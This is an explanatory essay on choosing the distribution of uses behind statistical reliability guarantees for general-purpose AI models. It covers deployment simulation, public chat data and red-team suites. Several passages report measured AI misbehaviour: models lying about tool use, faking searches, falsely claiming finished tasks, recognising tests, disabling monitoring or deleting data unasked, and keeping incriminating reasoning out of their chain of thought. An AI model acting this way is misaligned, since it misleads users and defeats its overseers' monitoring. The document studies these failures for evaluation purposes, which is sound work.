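# Defining a reference distribution for guarantees on general-purpose AI models

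## Why a statistical guarantee needs a distribution of uses

A statistical guarantee for an AI system is a claim that the system fails with at most a certain probability. Engineers have long made such claims about software that shuts down nuclear reactors. Researchers now want to make them about general-purpose AI models, which answer questions, write code and, as agents, carry out whole tasks with tools such as web browsers. A failure probability always refers to some population of uses from which the next use will come. The probability distribution over that population is the guarantee's reference distribution. The plant largely determines this distribution for reactor software, but people can ask a general-purpose model almost anything, and researchers disagree about which distribution to use for it and whether any would be adequate.

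Suppose a developer announces that its assistant "fails at most once in 1,000 uses, with 95% confidence". This gives the failure probability and the confidence level. To know what the developer has promised, a customer or a regulator would also need the version of the system, the definition of failure and the distribution of uses.

### The parts of a guarantee

According to *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026), a system's version includes the model weights, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the decoding settings, retrieval, filters, caching and routing, because a change in any of them can make earlier test results less relevant. Zhao cites Chen and colleagues, who found that versions of ChatGPT tested only months apart behaved substantially differently.

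Failure is harder to define for a language model than for ordinary software, where engineers can compare what a program does with its specification. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) note in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* that language models have no specification, so evaluators instead count factual errors or departures from expert answers as failures. The measured success rate depends on the definition they choose. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 47.1% of 257 programming tasks when only its first solution counted, and on 49.4% when one correct solution in three was enough. Whoever judges the outcomes can also make mistakes. Human raters disagree, and models that act as judges tend to favour longer answers and answers like their own.

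Readers often confuse the failure probability with the confidence level. The failure probability, "once in 1,000", describes the system in use, while the confidence level, "95%", describes the sampling procedure. If testers repeated the test many times with fresh samples, at least 95% of the bounds they computed would lie at or above the true failure probability. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, warn against treating a system that has passed such a test as though its failure probability were now known to equal the target. The true value may still be worse, and the test does not show by how much. Requirements do not always give a number for the confidence level. For example, STUK, the Finnish nuclear regulator, quotes a national rule that a reactor's emergency shutdown must fail on fewer than 1 in 100,000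 demands "with a good confidence".

The distribution enters through the definition of the failure probability itself. Let P(x) be the share of all uses that are of kind x, and let f(x) be the chance that the system fails on a use of that kind. The failure probability p is then a sum over all uses:

p = Σ P(x) · f(x)

In the textbook case of a fixed program that resets after every use, f(x) is either 0 or 1, because the same input always produces the same output. For a language model, f(x) can also be anywhere in between, because the model samples its answers at random and one kind of use x usually includes many wordings of what is, to the user, the same request. These differences can have a large effect. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which changing the prompt format without changing the meaning moved the accuracy of one model, LLaMA-2-13B, by up to 76 percentage points.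 Testers can measure f(x) by running the system, but P(x) depends on the people who use the system, so testers can't learn it by inspecting the model.

### What a run of clean tests establishes

The simplest guarantee comes from a test in which nothing goes wrong. Suppose testers draw n uses independently from P and see no failure. If the failure probability is p, each draw passes with probability 1 − p, and all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. A high value of p would make such a clean run very unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of a clean run has dropped to exactly 5%:

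(1 − p)^n = 0.05, and therefore p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for large n the bound is close to 3/n. Three hundred draws without a failure give a bound of about 1%, and 3,000 give about 0.1%, which is the developer's "once in 1,000". Lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many tests. To support the Finnish figure of 1 in 100,000 at 95% confidence, testers would need about 300,000 demands without a failure.

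Littlewood and Wright describe a utility that took this approach. The software-based primary protection system of a nuclear reactor was designed to fail at most once in 1,000 demands, a modest target because the plant had other lines of defence. A demand was a set of sensor readings that required the system to shut the reactor down and keep it safe. At 99% confidence, the formula requires 4,603 demands without a failure, and the utility planned to run 5,000. If the testers had continued after one failure, they would have needed 6,636 demands in total to support the same claim. The utility offered the test voluntarily, and the regulator based its licensing decision on qualitative arguments instead.

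The calculation depended on the parties' prior agreement that the utility's simulator could produce demands statistically representative of those the system would meet in operation. The derivation above relies on that agreement when it uses the word "draw". If testers draw from some other distribution Q, the same algebra gives a valid bound on the failure probability under Q, but no bound under P. Suppose that real users make a certain kind of request 2% of the time, that the system fails on half of these requests, and that the test set contains none of them. Three thousand failure-free draws would still yield a bound of 0.1%, while users would meet a failure in at least 1% of uses. Thirty thousand failure-free draws would tighten the bound to 0.01% without changing the failure rate for users.

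The draws must also be independent. Observations that come in clusters, such as several turns of one conversation, carry less information than the same number of independent observations. Statistical methods can correct for clustering if testers know which observations belong together, but fixing a test set that leaves out part of the population requires collecting different tests.

Newer kinds of guarantee need the same assumption. Dobriban (2025), in *Statistical Methods in Generative AI*, explains how a developer can make a model decline to answer when a risk score is high and still keep the rate of refusals below a chosen level. Suppose the developer scores the model's answers to 999 calibration prompts and sets the threshold at the 950th lowest score. If the next prompt comes from the same distribution as the calibration prompts, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 possible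 ranks, so it has a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold. The argument works whatever shape the distribution has, which matters because the distribution represents the behaviour of future users, as Dobriban says, and nobody fully knows it. But the guarantee still requires calibration prompts that are representative of those users, which the mathematics cannot ensure.

### The operational profile

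Software reliability engineers, who measure how often programs fail in service, call P(x) the operational profile, meaning the frequencies with which different demands occur in actual use. For a system that acts only when called on, the sum above gives the probability of failure on demand. The National Academies, writing on software testing, define the population as every possible scenario of use, each with its frequency, and insist that a description of it include infrequent and exceptional scenarios as well as common ones.

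This is demanding but feasible for a nuclear plant. In *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Safety-Related Digital System* (2017), Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues tested the control system of an experimental loop in an American research reactor. They started from the plant's existing risk assessment, which lists the sequences of events that could lead to an accident and how likely each is. They simulated the pressures, temperatures and flows that selected sequences would produce, then fed 10,000 of the resulting test cases to the system. None triggered a defect in its digital logic. By the formula above, this result bounds the failure probability at about 0.03% with 95% confidence, for demands of the sort that the risk assessment foresaw. Chu and colleagues are explicit that the failure probability depends on the type of demand. A loss of coolant and a ruptured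 steam-generator tube would send a protection system different patterns of readings and exercise different parts of its program, so the same software might be more likely to fail in one case than in the other.

The profile also allows a claim about a series of future tasks, which is what most users care about. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues define the reliability of a language model as the probability that it completes a given number of future tasks without failure, where the tasks are drawn independently from a given operational profile. For n tasks, this is (1 − p)^n, the same expression as in the clean-run derivation, where p is the probability of failure on a single task. If p is exactly one in 1,000, the system has about a 90% chance of completing 100 tasks without failure, but only a 37% chance of completing 1,000. A guarantee that sounds strict for a single use can therefore be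 weak for a firm that runs the model all day.

### One model under different task mixes

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues propose HIP-LLM, a framework that estimates a model's success rate on each kind of task and then combines the estimates with weights from an operational profile. Two reading tests in their study show how much the weights can matter. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly answered 90.9% of the yes-or-no questions about short passages in BoolQ and 55.2% of the high-school-level multiple-choice comprehension questions in RACE-H.

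If four in five of a user's reading tasks resemble BoolQ, the user can expect a success rate of 83.8% (0.8 × 90.9 + 0.2 × 55.2). A second user with the reverse proportions can expect only 62.3%, even though the model and the test results are the same. Over ten tasks in a row, the first user has a 17% chance of seeing no failures, and the second has less than a 1% chance.

These mixes are illustrations, as are the study's, which gave RACE-H a weight of 10%, 51.7% or 90%. The 51.7% comes from the relative sizes of the two datasets, a stand-in that the study describes as unsuitable for a real deployment. The 55.2% calls for caution because GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model from the same family, scored 82.0% on RACE-H, and because one passage of the study ranks GPT-4o second among the four models on that test, which is inconsistent with its table of scores. Even if the 55.2% is wrong, the weights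 will affect the result for any model that performs unevenly across tasks.

The weights matter much less when a model performs about equally well across uses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% and 84.0% on the same two tests, so the most extreme mixes in the study would move its success rate only between 89.4% and 84.6%. In a simulation with a known true success rate of 58.6%, replacing the true weights with weights taken from dataset sizes shifted the estimates by less than one percentage point. A guarantee can therefore still hold when the distribution is wrong, but a tester can know this only after measuring the system on every kind of use in the right distribution.

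Benchmark scores include these weights even if nobody chose them. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues examined two earlier statistical methods for evaluating language models, Miller's confidence intervals for benchmark scores and a Bayesian framework called HiBayES. They found that both methods assume the dataset is representative of use and don't model use explicitly. The average failure rate on a benchmark is the probability of failure for a population in which each question is equally common, and few users' questions are distributed that way.

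### Why a general-purpose model is harder than a shutdown system

A reactor protection system has one task. Physics and the plant's design limit the demands it can face, its software stays fixed between approved changes, and demands are so far apart in time that one hardly affects the next. Zhao compares this case with a language-model service. The assessor of plant software must justify a distribution of demands for a particular plant and mission, whereas the distribution for a language-model service covers users, intentions, languages, conversation histories, retrieved documents and serving conditions, and it changes while the service runs.

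A general-purpose model has no fixed task, so there is no natural list of values for x. A risk assessment can list the ways a reactor loses coolant, but nobody has a comparable list of what people type into an assistant. Developers can consult their records, but Zhao points out that important groups of tasks may be sparse in them, that privacy restricts what developers can learn about individual users, and that users leave feedback selectively.

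Programmers, schoolchildren and insurance clerks may all use one model, but each group has its own operational profile and therefore its own failure probability. A single failure probability for the whole service is an average in which the heaviest users count most, and it may not match any user's experience. One response is to make the claim only for a named group of users, but the guarantee then doesn't cover everyone else who uses the model.

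New tools also change the distribution. When a developer connects a model to a mailbox or a payment system, users start to make requests that no earlier record could contain, and the model's mistakes may now include sending money as well as writing bad text. Zhao argues that for agents, the profile would have to cover the state of the environment, the available tools, the agent's permissions and the points at which people intervene. Assessors would also have to look at intermediate actions and side effects, since an agent can do damage on the way to a correct final answer. Zhao leaves a full framework for agents to future research. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues exclude agents from their model because it assumes that every task starts in a fresh session with no memory of the last.

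Researchers and developers have given five broad answers to the question of which distribution to use. Some take logged usage, the recorded conversations or agent runs of a deployed system, as the best available evidence of what users will do next. Others rely on curated suites, sets of test inputs, including deliberate attacks, that people or programs have chosen to probe particular behaviours. A developer can instead limit the guarantee to stated users and conditions of use, as makers of automated vehicles do when they declare the roads, weather and speeds a driving system is designed for. A more ambitious approach is to try to extend the guarantee to uses that do not exist yet. Finally, some researchers hold that nobody can specify the distribution for an open-ended system in advance, so assurance has to come from arguments that do not need one.

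## Guarantees over logged usage

A company that runs a popular assistant has a record of what people ask it. If the company picks conversations from that record at random, each one is a draw from the assistant's recent operational profile, and nobody has to list the kinds of use or estimate how common each one is. Requests that no tester would have thought of turn up in the sample about as often as users make them. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some failures appear only across the full range of real use, however much the developer tests the model beforehand.

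Random sampling also yields failure rates for ordinary use. Developers usually fill their safety tests with prompts that they expect to cause trouble, so the failure rate on those tests does not measure how often users will meet a failure. OpenAI gives this warning about its own benchmark of difficult prompts in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model. A rate measured on ordinary traffic before release is a forecast that the developer can check against the rate after release.

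OpenAI has tried this at scale with a method it calls Deployment Simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came from four successive models in the GPT-5 series, all "Thinking" versions that reason at length before answering.

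### From old conversations to a forecast

To forecast how GPT-5.4 will behave, the researchers start with traffic from its predecessor, GPT-5.2. They draw user messages uniformly at random. For each one, they keep only the conversation up to and including that message, which they call the prefix. GPT-5.4 then writes the next reply in a setting that resembles the live service.

An automated audit searches the new replies for previously unrecorded kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers add any important ones to their list of known categories and write a fixed grading prompt for each category. A grader model applies these prompts to the new replies, and the share it flags in each category is the forecast for that category. After release, the same model and prompts are used to grade GPT-5.4's real traffic and check how close the forecast came.

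The list for GPT-5.4 had 20 categories. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as harassment, sexual material and replies that encourage emotional dependence on the assistant. Most of the other nine were forms of misalignment, in which the model acts against the intentions of its developer or user. Examples include inventing the output of a tool and falsely claiming to have finished a task.

In the notation of the previous section, the forecast is Σ P_old(x) · f_sim(x), where P_old is the distribution of prefixes under the old model and f_sim(x) is the new model's failure rate on prefixes of kind x in the simulated setting. The failure rate users will experience is Σ P_new(x) · f_real(x), where P_new is the distribution of prefixes under the new model and f_real(x) is its failure rate in the real service. The forecast can be wrong if people change what they ask or if the simulated setting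 differs from the real service.

The method covers only one reply. The prefix contains GPT-5.2's earlier answers, and the method does not show how the user would have responded to GPT-5.4. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. The method also samples single turns, so long conversations get more weight than short ones. This choice matters for any guarantee, and a later section examines it.

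### How the forecasts fared

The researchers registered three hypotheses before they looked at GPT-5.4's production results. The first was that the simulation would beat a naive forecast that every rate would stay the same as under the previous model. The second was that it would beat estimates from Challenging Prompts, an OpenAI test suite of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. The third was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in GPT-5.4's traffic above a rate of about 0.003%.

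A selection of the results for GPT-5.4 shows the range of outcomes, in flagged replies per 100,000:

| Category | GPT-5.2 in service | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
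| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method's most accurate forecast was for lying about tools. The rate tripled between the two models, and the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly. Its worst forecast, 21 times too low, was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search.

The simulation came closer than the naive forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66), so the results did not support the first hypothesis. The score measures how improbable the observed number of incidents was under each forecast, so it penalizes large misses in common categories the most. The simulation gained nearly as much on lying about tools as it lost on fabricated facts, and a further loss on calculator hacking left it behind overall.

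OpenAI's own summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all its forecasts, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7. Across 60 pairs of category and model, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easier to achieve here because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times more common than others under every model. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the naive forecast.

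The simulation did better in categories whose production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, which Williams and colleagues analyzed separately. Among the harmful-content categories that Challenging Prompts also covers, the simulation predicted the direction of 12 of 13 such changes (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the test suite. Across all tracked categories with changes this large, it predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, it also predicted the rate more closely than the naive forecast in 8 of the 11 categories that changed this much, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less.

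OpenAI reasonably argues that large changes matter most for a release decision. But a developer learns only after release which categories changed, so it can't use this result to decide beforehand which forecasts to trust. The comparison also puts the naive forecast at a disadvantage, since that forecast by definition misses each of these changes by a factor of at least 1.5. The test suite got the direction of change wrong six times, and three of those errors were for extremism, where it recorded no failures for any model and so predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation still does better, with 9 of 10 directions right against the test suite's 7 of 10, but these are very few cases.

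The history of the registration also weakens the case for the second hypothesis. The team filed its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.4. It then improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The first set did not significantly outperform Challenging Prompts (p = 0.13), but the second did (p = 0.006). After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found a coding error that had made the rival estimates look worse than they were, and correcting it raised the p-value to 0.047. They say this final result is not confirmatory.

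The third hypothesis comes closest to a guarantee in the sense of the previous section. The team assumed that its audit would catch any new behaviour that occurred at least ten times among roughly 700,000 sampled GPT-5.4 conversations. A behaviour with a true rate of 0.00286% would occur 20 times on average and would have a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. If there are at most ten such behaviours, the chance that the audit misses at least one of them is at most 5%. The audit found nothing new, which is consistent with the hypothesis.

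This bound is about seven times looser than the 3/n rule would give, because the audit needs ten examples instead of one and has to allow for ten behaviours at once. The bound also depends on the assumption about the audit, and the only evidence for that assumption is one retrospective success. The audit, run on simulated GPT-5.1 traffic, would have found calculator hacking, which was then a new and fairly common behaviour, before release.

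### Where the errors came from

Once GPT-5.4 was deployed, the researchers could separate the two sources of error by drawing prefixes from its own traffic and having it regenerate the replies. These prefixes reflected the model's actual usage, so any gap between the simulated and real rates had to come from the simulated setting. Comparing this run with the original, which used GPT-5.2's prefixes, isolated the effect of the change in usage.

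The simulated setting caused most of the largest errors. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect copy of the live service, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. They suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that ran the model in the simulation and the software used in production, which they say they have since fixed. The two kinds of error can also partly cancel, so an accurate overall forecast does not prove that both were small.

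This result mostly supports using logged usage as a reference distribution. Usage under one model predicted usage under the next fairly well, at least within a single product line over a few months. The researchers warn against applying the result to a release that gives the model very different abilities. They also found that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between models, and they suggest sampling from the most recent traffic. A later section covers the evidence on how usage changes.

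The calculator-hacking error also shows that a confidence level can guarantee little when the test setting is wrong. OpenAI says the method cannot measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, which suggests samples of roughly that size. In 200,000 replies, the estimated rate of 1.7 per 100,000 would mean about three flagged replies, and the usual 95% upper bound would be about 4 per 100,000. GPT-5.4's actual rate was 35 per 100,000. Simulating more replies would have narrowed the confidence interval without correcting the estimate.

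The same graders label the simulated and the real replies, so if they consistently overlook a failure, both measured rates are too low and the forecast can still look accurate. This matters little for predicting whether a flagged behaviour will become more common, but a guarantee has to bound all failures, including those the graders miss. Several misalignment categories also depend on the model's chain of thought, its written reasoning before the answer, and Williams and colleagues note that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions.

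### Whether the model can tell it is being tested

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it will in deployment. In that case, f(x) is wrong even if every prompt comes from the right distribution. Real conversations should help because they look like ordinary use.

Williams and colleagues tested this on GPT-5.2. They gave a second copy of the model complete transcripts and asked whether each came from ordinary use or from an evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with 98.9% to 100% of transcripts across six groups of conventional tests, including public benchmarks in mathematics and programming. Many of the tests were recognisable from exam-style questions or requests for a file named solution.py. The real conversations mislabelled as evaluations mostly involved users who were trying out the model or wanted help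 with schoolwork.

GPT-5.2's reasoning followed the same pattern. It mentioned a possible alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of simulated ones and 26.8% of tests designed to reveal scheming. The rates were 0.12%, 0.076% and 61.9% for a broader measure that counts any reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model.

The contrast is partly between real and invented prompts. OpenAI notes that many of the safety tests it uses also draw on production traffic and avoid this problem. A curated suite built from real conversations could therefore have the same advantage, but the frequencies would still be unknown.

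### Coding agents and simulated tools

Replaying a chat is fairly easy, because the text contains most of the necessary context. Replaying a coding agent's task is harder, because the agent reads files, runs programs and calls other services, sometimes hundreds of times, and those files and services have changed by the time of the test. Researchers cannot safely connect an unreleased model to the live systems, since it might delete data or leak secrets, which is the kind of behaviour the test is meant to reveal.

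Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate tool responses for about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent, when it was running GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 redid the final turn of each task, while a copy of GPT-5.4 supplied the tool responses. This simulator had access to the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and their responses, and read-only network services. If a command needed nothing from outside, the simulator could run it on the copied code and return the actual result.

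To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge model one real and one simulated continuation and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 redid its own tasks, its rates of misaligned behaviour were close to those in the real traffic.

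OpenAI used the method again before it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to the Astra system card, Astra and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol each redid the final turn of 54,218 internal Codex tasks. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%) for serious misalignment, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting cloud data without asking. Astra's count alone gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.08% on the rate of such flags. That bound applies to tasks from OpenAI's own engineers, run with simulated tools. OpenAI advises against reading the results as a direct measure of safety for outside customers, who use the agent differently.

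The realism figures were weaker than in the earlier experiment. The judge mistook Astra's simulated runs for the real ones 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI puts more weight on the judge's 42.6% because the original traffic came from a mixture of models. But the judge was a copy of Sol, so its failure to spot a simulation does not show that Astra also failed. A better reply to the concern about test awareness is that Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol among tasks where neither model voiced any suspicion. Even this comparison depends on what the models wrote down. The monitor judges misalignment from the chain of thought, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there.

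### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Only the developer can sample its own traffic. A regulator or academic who wants to check a forecast needs a substitute. The best-known is WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. The conversations come from people who agreed to have their anonymised chats published in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

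Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last reply in 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the misbehaviour rates with those in production. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for simulations based on recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat estimates also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a respectable result, given that the conversations were two to three years old and came from volunteers.

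Individual predictions vary widely around the averages. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026), Sheahan and Carroll extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of WildChat predictions fell within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. An auditor who measured 10 failures per 100,000 on WildChat would therefore have to allow for a production rate between about 1 and 110 per 100,000. Errors were far larger in the six categories most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting completed work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting, so they offer few opportunities for such failures.

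Outsiders usually can't see the chain of thought either. In the study by Williams and colleagues, removing it raised the average error in the misalignment categories from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant. Sheahan and Carroll found a much larger loss for one category, concealed uncertainty, where the grader has to compare the chain of thought with the response to the user.

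WildChat is more useful for comparing developers. Sheahan and Carroll sampled replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts from 15 models built by four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to flag anything it judged misaligned. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating synthetic alignment tests, the two rankings agreed closely (rank correlation 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll leave open whether this is because ordinary chats reveal something about high-stakes behaviour or only because both methods pick up general quality. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models, although replacing it with an older OpenAI model hardly changed the ranking.

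Anyone can recompute a guarantee over WildChat. But the evidence for its relevance to present-day users came from OpenAI's private records, so outsiders cannot repeat the check. The error factors measured for OpenAI's models also may not apply to another company's users. Sheahan and Carroll propose that developers validate public collections against their own traffic and publish the results, which would at least give auditors a known margin of error for each provider.

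### From private logs to a table of uses

A developer can also publish a description of its traffic without releasing any conversations. Anthropic's Clio, introduced in December 2024, produces this kind of description. A language model first extracts the main attributes of each conversation, such as the topic and the user's task. Software then groups conversations with similar attributes, and a model writes a title and summary for each group under instructions to omit identifying details. Clio discards groups with too few users or conversations and arranges the rest in a hierarchy from broad to narrow. Analysts can study this hierarchy instead of reading the conversations.

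The output is a rough operational profile. An outside tester could write prompts for every category, measure the failure rate in each and weight it by the category's published share, as HIP-LLM does with tasks. A customer could use its own shares instead.

However, failure rates can vary widely within a category. For example, "help with medication" includes both questions about when to take a pill and questions about fatal doses. A tester who writes prompts from the category's title has to guess the mixture, whereas a sample of real prefixes preserves it. The size threshold that protects privacy also removes the rarest uses, which may include some of the most dangerous. A profile of this kind is therefore better suited to bounding common failures than to ruling out unusual ones.

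### Whose usage the logs leave out

The strongest objection to logged usage is that researchers may study only part of it. Williams and colleagues took their ChatGPT data only from users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. They excluded ChatGPT Enterprise customers, software that uses the models through OpenAI's programming interface (the API), employees, Codex users, Temporary Chats and all conversations with attached files. They acknowledge that their rates describe only this filtered part of ChatGPT usage.

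The omissions probably matter, though nobody has published figures on how much. People may choose a Temporary Chat because the subject is sensitive, and attached files can include long documents and images that a text-only sample would miss. If the model fails more often in the omitted traffic, a larger sample with the same omissions will not reveal it.

Some of these gaps are practical. Williams and colleagues attribute the exclusion of attachments to limits in their software, and their work on Codex shows that the method can extend beyond chat. Developers could also run a simulation and state a bound for each product separately. The gap left by users who don't share their data is harder to close. Where its privacy terms allow, a developer could compare the broad categories of use among people who share their data and people who don't, then reweight the sample to match. This corrects for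 differences in how often each group makes certain requests, but not for differences in how the model treats requests within the same category. Otherwise, the guarantee should state which part of usage it covers.

A developer that holds the only copy of the data also chooses the sample and the graders, and then reports whether its forecasts came true. Registering forecasts in advance limits its ability to make these choices in its own favour. Deployment Simulation discloses its mid-course revision and two errors that had made its method look better, but outsiders would have struggled to find either error. A regulator who relied on such forecasts would need an auditor with access to the traffic, or at least a provider-specific comparison with public data.

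Sample size sets another limit. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million, yet a service handling 100 million conversations a day would produce about ten such failures daily. By the 3/n rule, a developer would need 30 million simulated conversations without a failure to support a bound of 1 in 10 million at 95% confidence, and a grader that almost never raised a false alarm. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily where failures are likely and correcting for the distortion afterwards. A later section describes this and other methods for rare failures. They add that even this would miss dangers from a model's new abilities if no old conversation calls on those abilities. For such cases, OpenAI still relies on red-teaming and on prompts its testers choose for the purpose.

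## Guarantees over curated and red-team test suites

Testers who write their own prompts can study requests that real traffic almost never contains. If one conversation in a million includes a request for help making a nerve agent, even a large random sample may contain none, but a tester can write 500 such requests. For harms this severe, a developer needs to know how the model responds before the first real request arrives.

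A curated suite also stays the same from one model to the next, so a difference in two models' results can't come from a difference in what users happened to ask. If the suite is public, a regulator or academic can run it to check the developer's published result without access to anyone's private conversations. Red-teamers, who try to make a model misbehave, can also adapt each attack to the model's last reply.

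Experience with conventional software supports aiming tests at suspected weak spots. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes a command and control system whose engineers repaired it after every failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose 3.7-fold, but the total testing time grew almost 12-fold. The faults that caused frequent failures were found early, and the remaining faults seldom caused failures. A tester who can guess where the remaining faults lie can test for them directly instead of waiting for them to cause failures by chance.

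### Finding faults and estimating failure rates

A test suite that is good at finding faults may still be useless for estimating how often users will encounter them. Software engineers call a defect in a program a fault and each occasion when the program misbehaves a failure, so one fault can cause thousands of failures or none.

The classic evidence comes from a study of large IBM systems that Adams published in 1984. Littlewood and Strigini report that about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. If a program had 1,000 faults and 333 of them were this rare, those 333 together would cause one failure every 15 years. A single fault that caused a failure once a month would cause 180 times as many. An engineer could therefore remove those 333 faults without noticeably helping a customer who runs one copy. Across 10,000 machines, however, they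 would cause about 670 failures a year, so whether they matter depends on how heavily people use the software.

Fault counts can even mislead people about which parts of a system are worst. Fenton and Ohlsson studied two releases of a major commercial system with many hundreds of modules. According to *What you can and cannot do with the basic metrics* (1999), which summarises their work, almost all the faults that testers found before release were in modules that later showed almost no faults in operation. Its explanation is that a high count before release is more likely to reflect extensive testing than poor quality. The researchers studied only one system and do not claim that the result generalises, but a long list of successful attacks on an AI model may likewise reflect a persistent red team rather than a weak model. The developer may also have fixed every item on the list since.

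A suite's failure percentage has a similar weakness, because adding harder prompts could raise it without any change in the model. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

### Reweighting a skewed suite

Such a conversion is possible when testers know how common each kind of request is, both in use and in the suite. As before, P(x) is the share of real uses that are of kind x, and f(x) is the model's failure rate on them. Let Q(x) be the share of the suite's prompts that are of kind x. Multiplying and dividing each term of the deployment failure rate by Q(x) gives:

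Σ P(x) · f(x) = Σ Q(x) · [P(x)/Q(x)] · f(x)

The right-hand side averages the results over the suite, weighting each by P(x)/Q(x). A kind of request that is ten times as common in the suite as in real use gets a weight of 0.1. Statisticians call this importance weighting.

Here is an invented suite of 1,000 prompts, half of them attacks:

| Kind of request | Share of real use | Prompts in suite | Failures | Weight per prompt |
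|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% | 200 | 1 | 4.85 |
| Sensitive advice | 2.9% | 300 | 12 | 0.097 |
| Attack | 0.1% | 500 | 100 | 0.002 |

The model fails on 113 prompts, or 11.3% of the suite. Adding up the weights of the failed prompts and dividing by 1,000 gives an estimated deployment failure rate of 0.62%.

The single failure on an ordinary prompt accounts for 78% of this estimate. If the model had passed that prompt, the estimate would be 0.14%, and if it had failed one more ordinary prompt, 1.1%. By a common rule of thumb, which divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights, the 1,000 prompts are equivalent to about 212 random draws from real use. The 500 attacks, which probably took the most work to write, hardly affect the estimate. With fewer ordinary prompts, each would have a larger weight and the estimate would be even less stable.

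Weighting also fails for uses that the suite leaves out. If Q(x) is zero, there is no result to weight, so the sum omits that kind of use. Suppose that 3% of real requests involve attached files and the suite contains none. The model might fail on all of those requests or on none, so the tester must allow for a failure rate up to three percentage points above the estimate of about 0.6%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two widely cited collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats. On a measure of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts scored about 0.18 against one another and less than 0.06 against the real queries. The gap suggests that many ordinary uses have no counterpart in these benchmarks, so reweighting the benchmark prompts could not account for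 them. It does not show that the benchmarks misrepresent real attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle whether they do.

Even with full coverage, testers need P(x), which they can get only from the developer's logs for a deployed assistant. Testers must also assume that the suite's prompts are typical of their kind. If the suite's attacks are cleverer than those users attempt, the measured 20% failure rate overstates the rate for real attacks, and weighting does not correct the error.

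### What a clean result can prove

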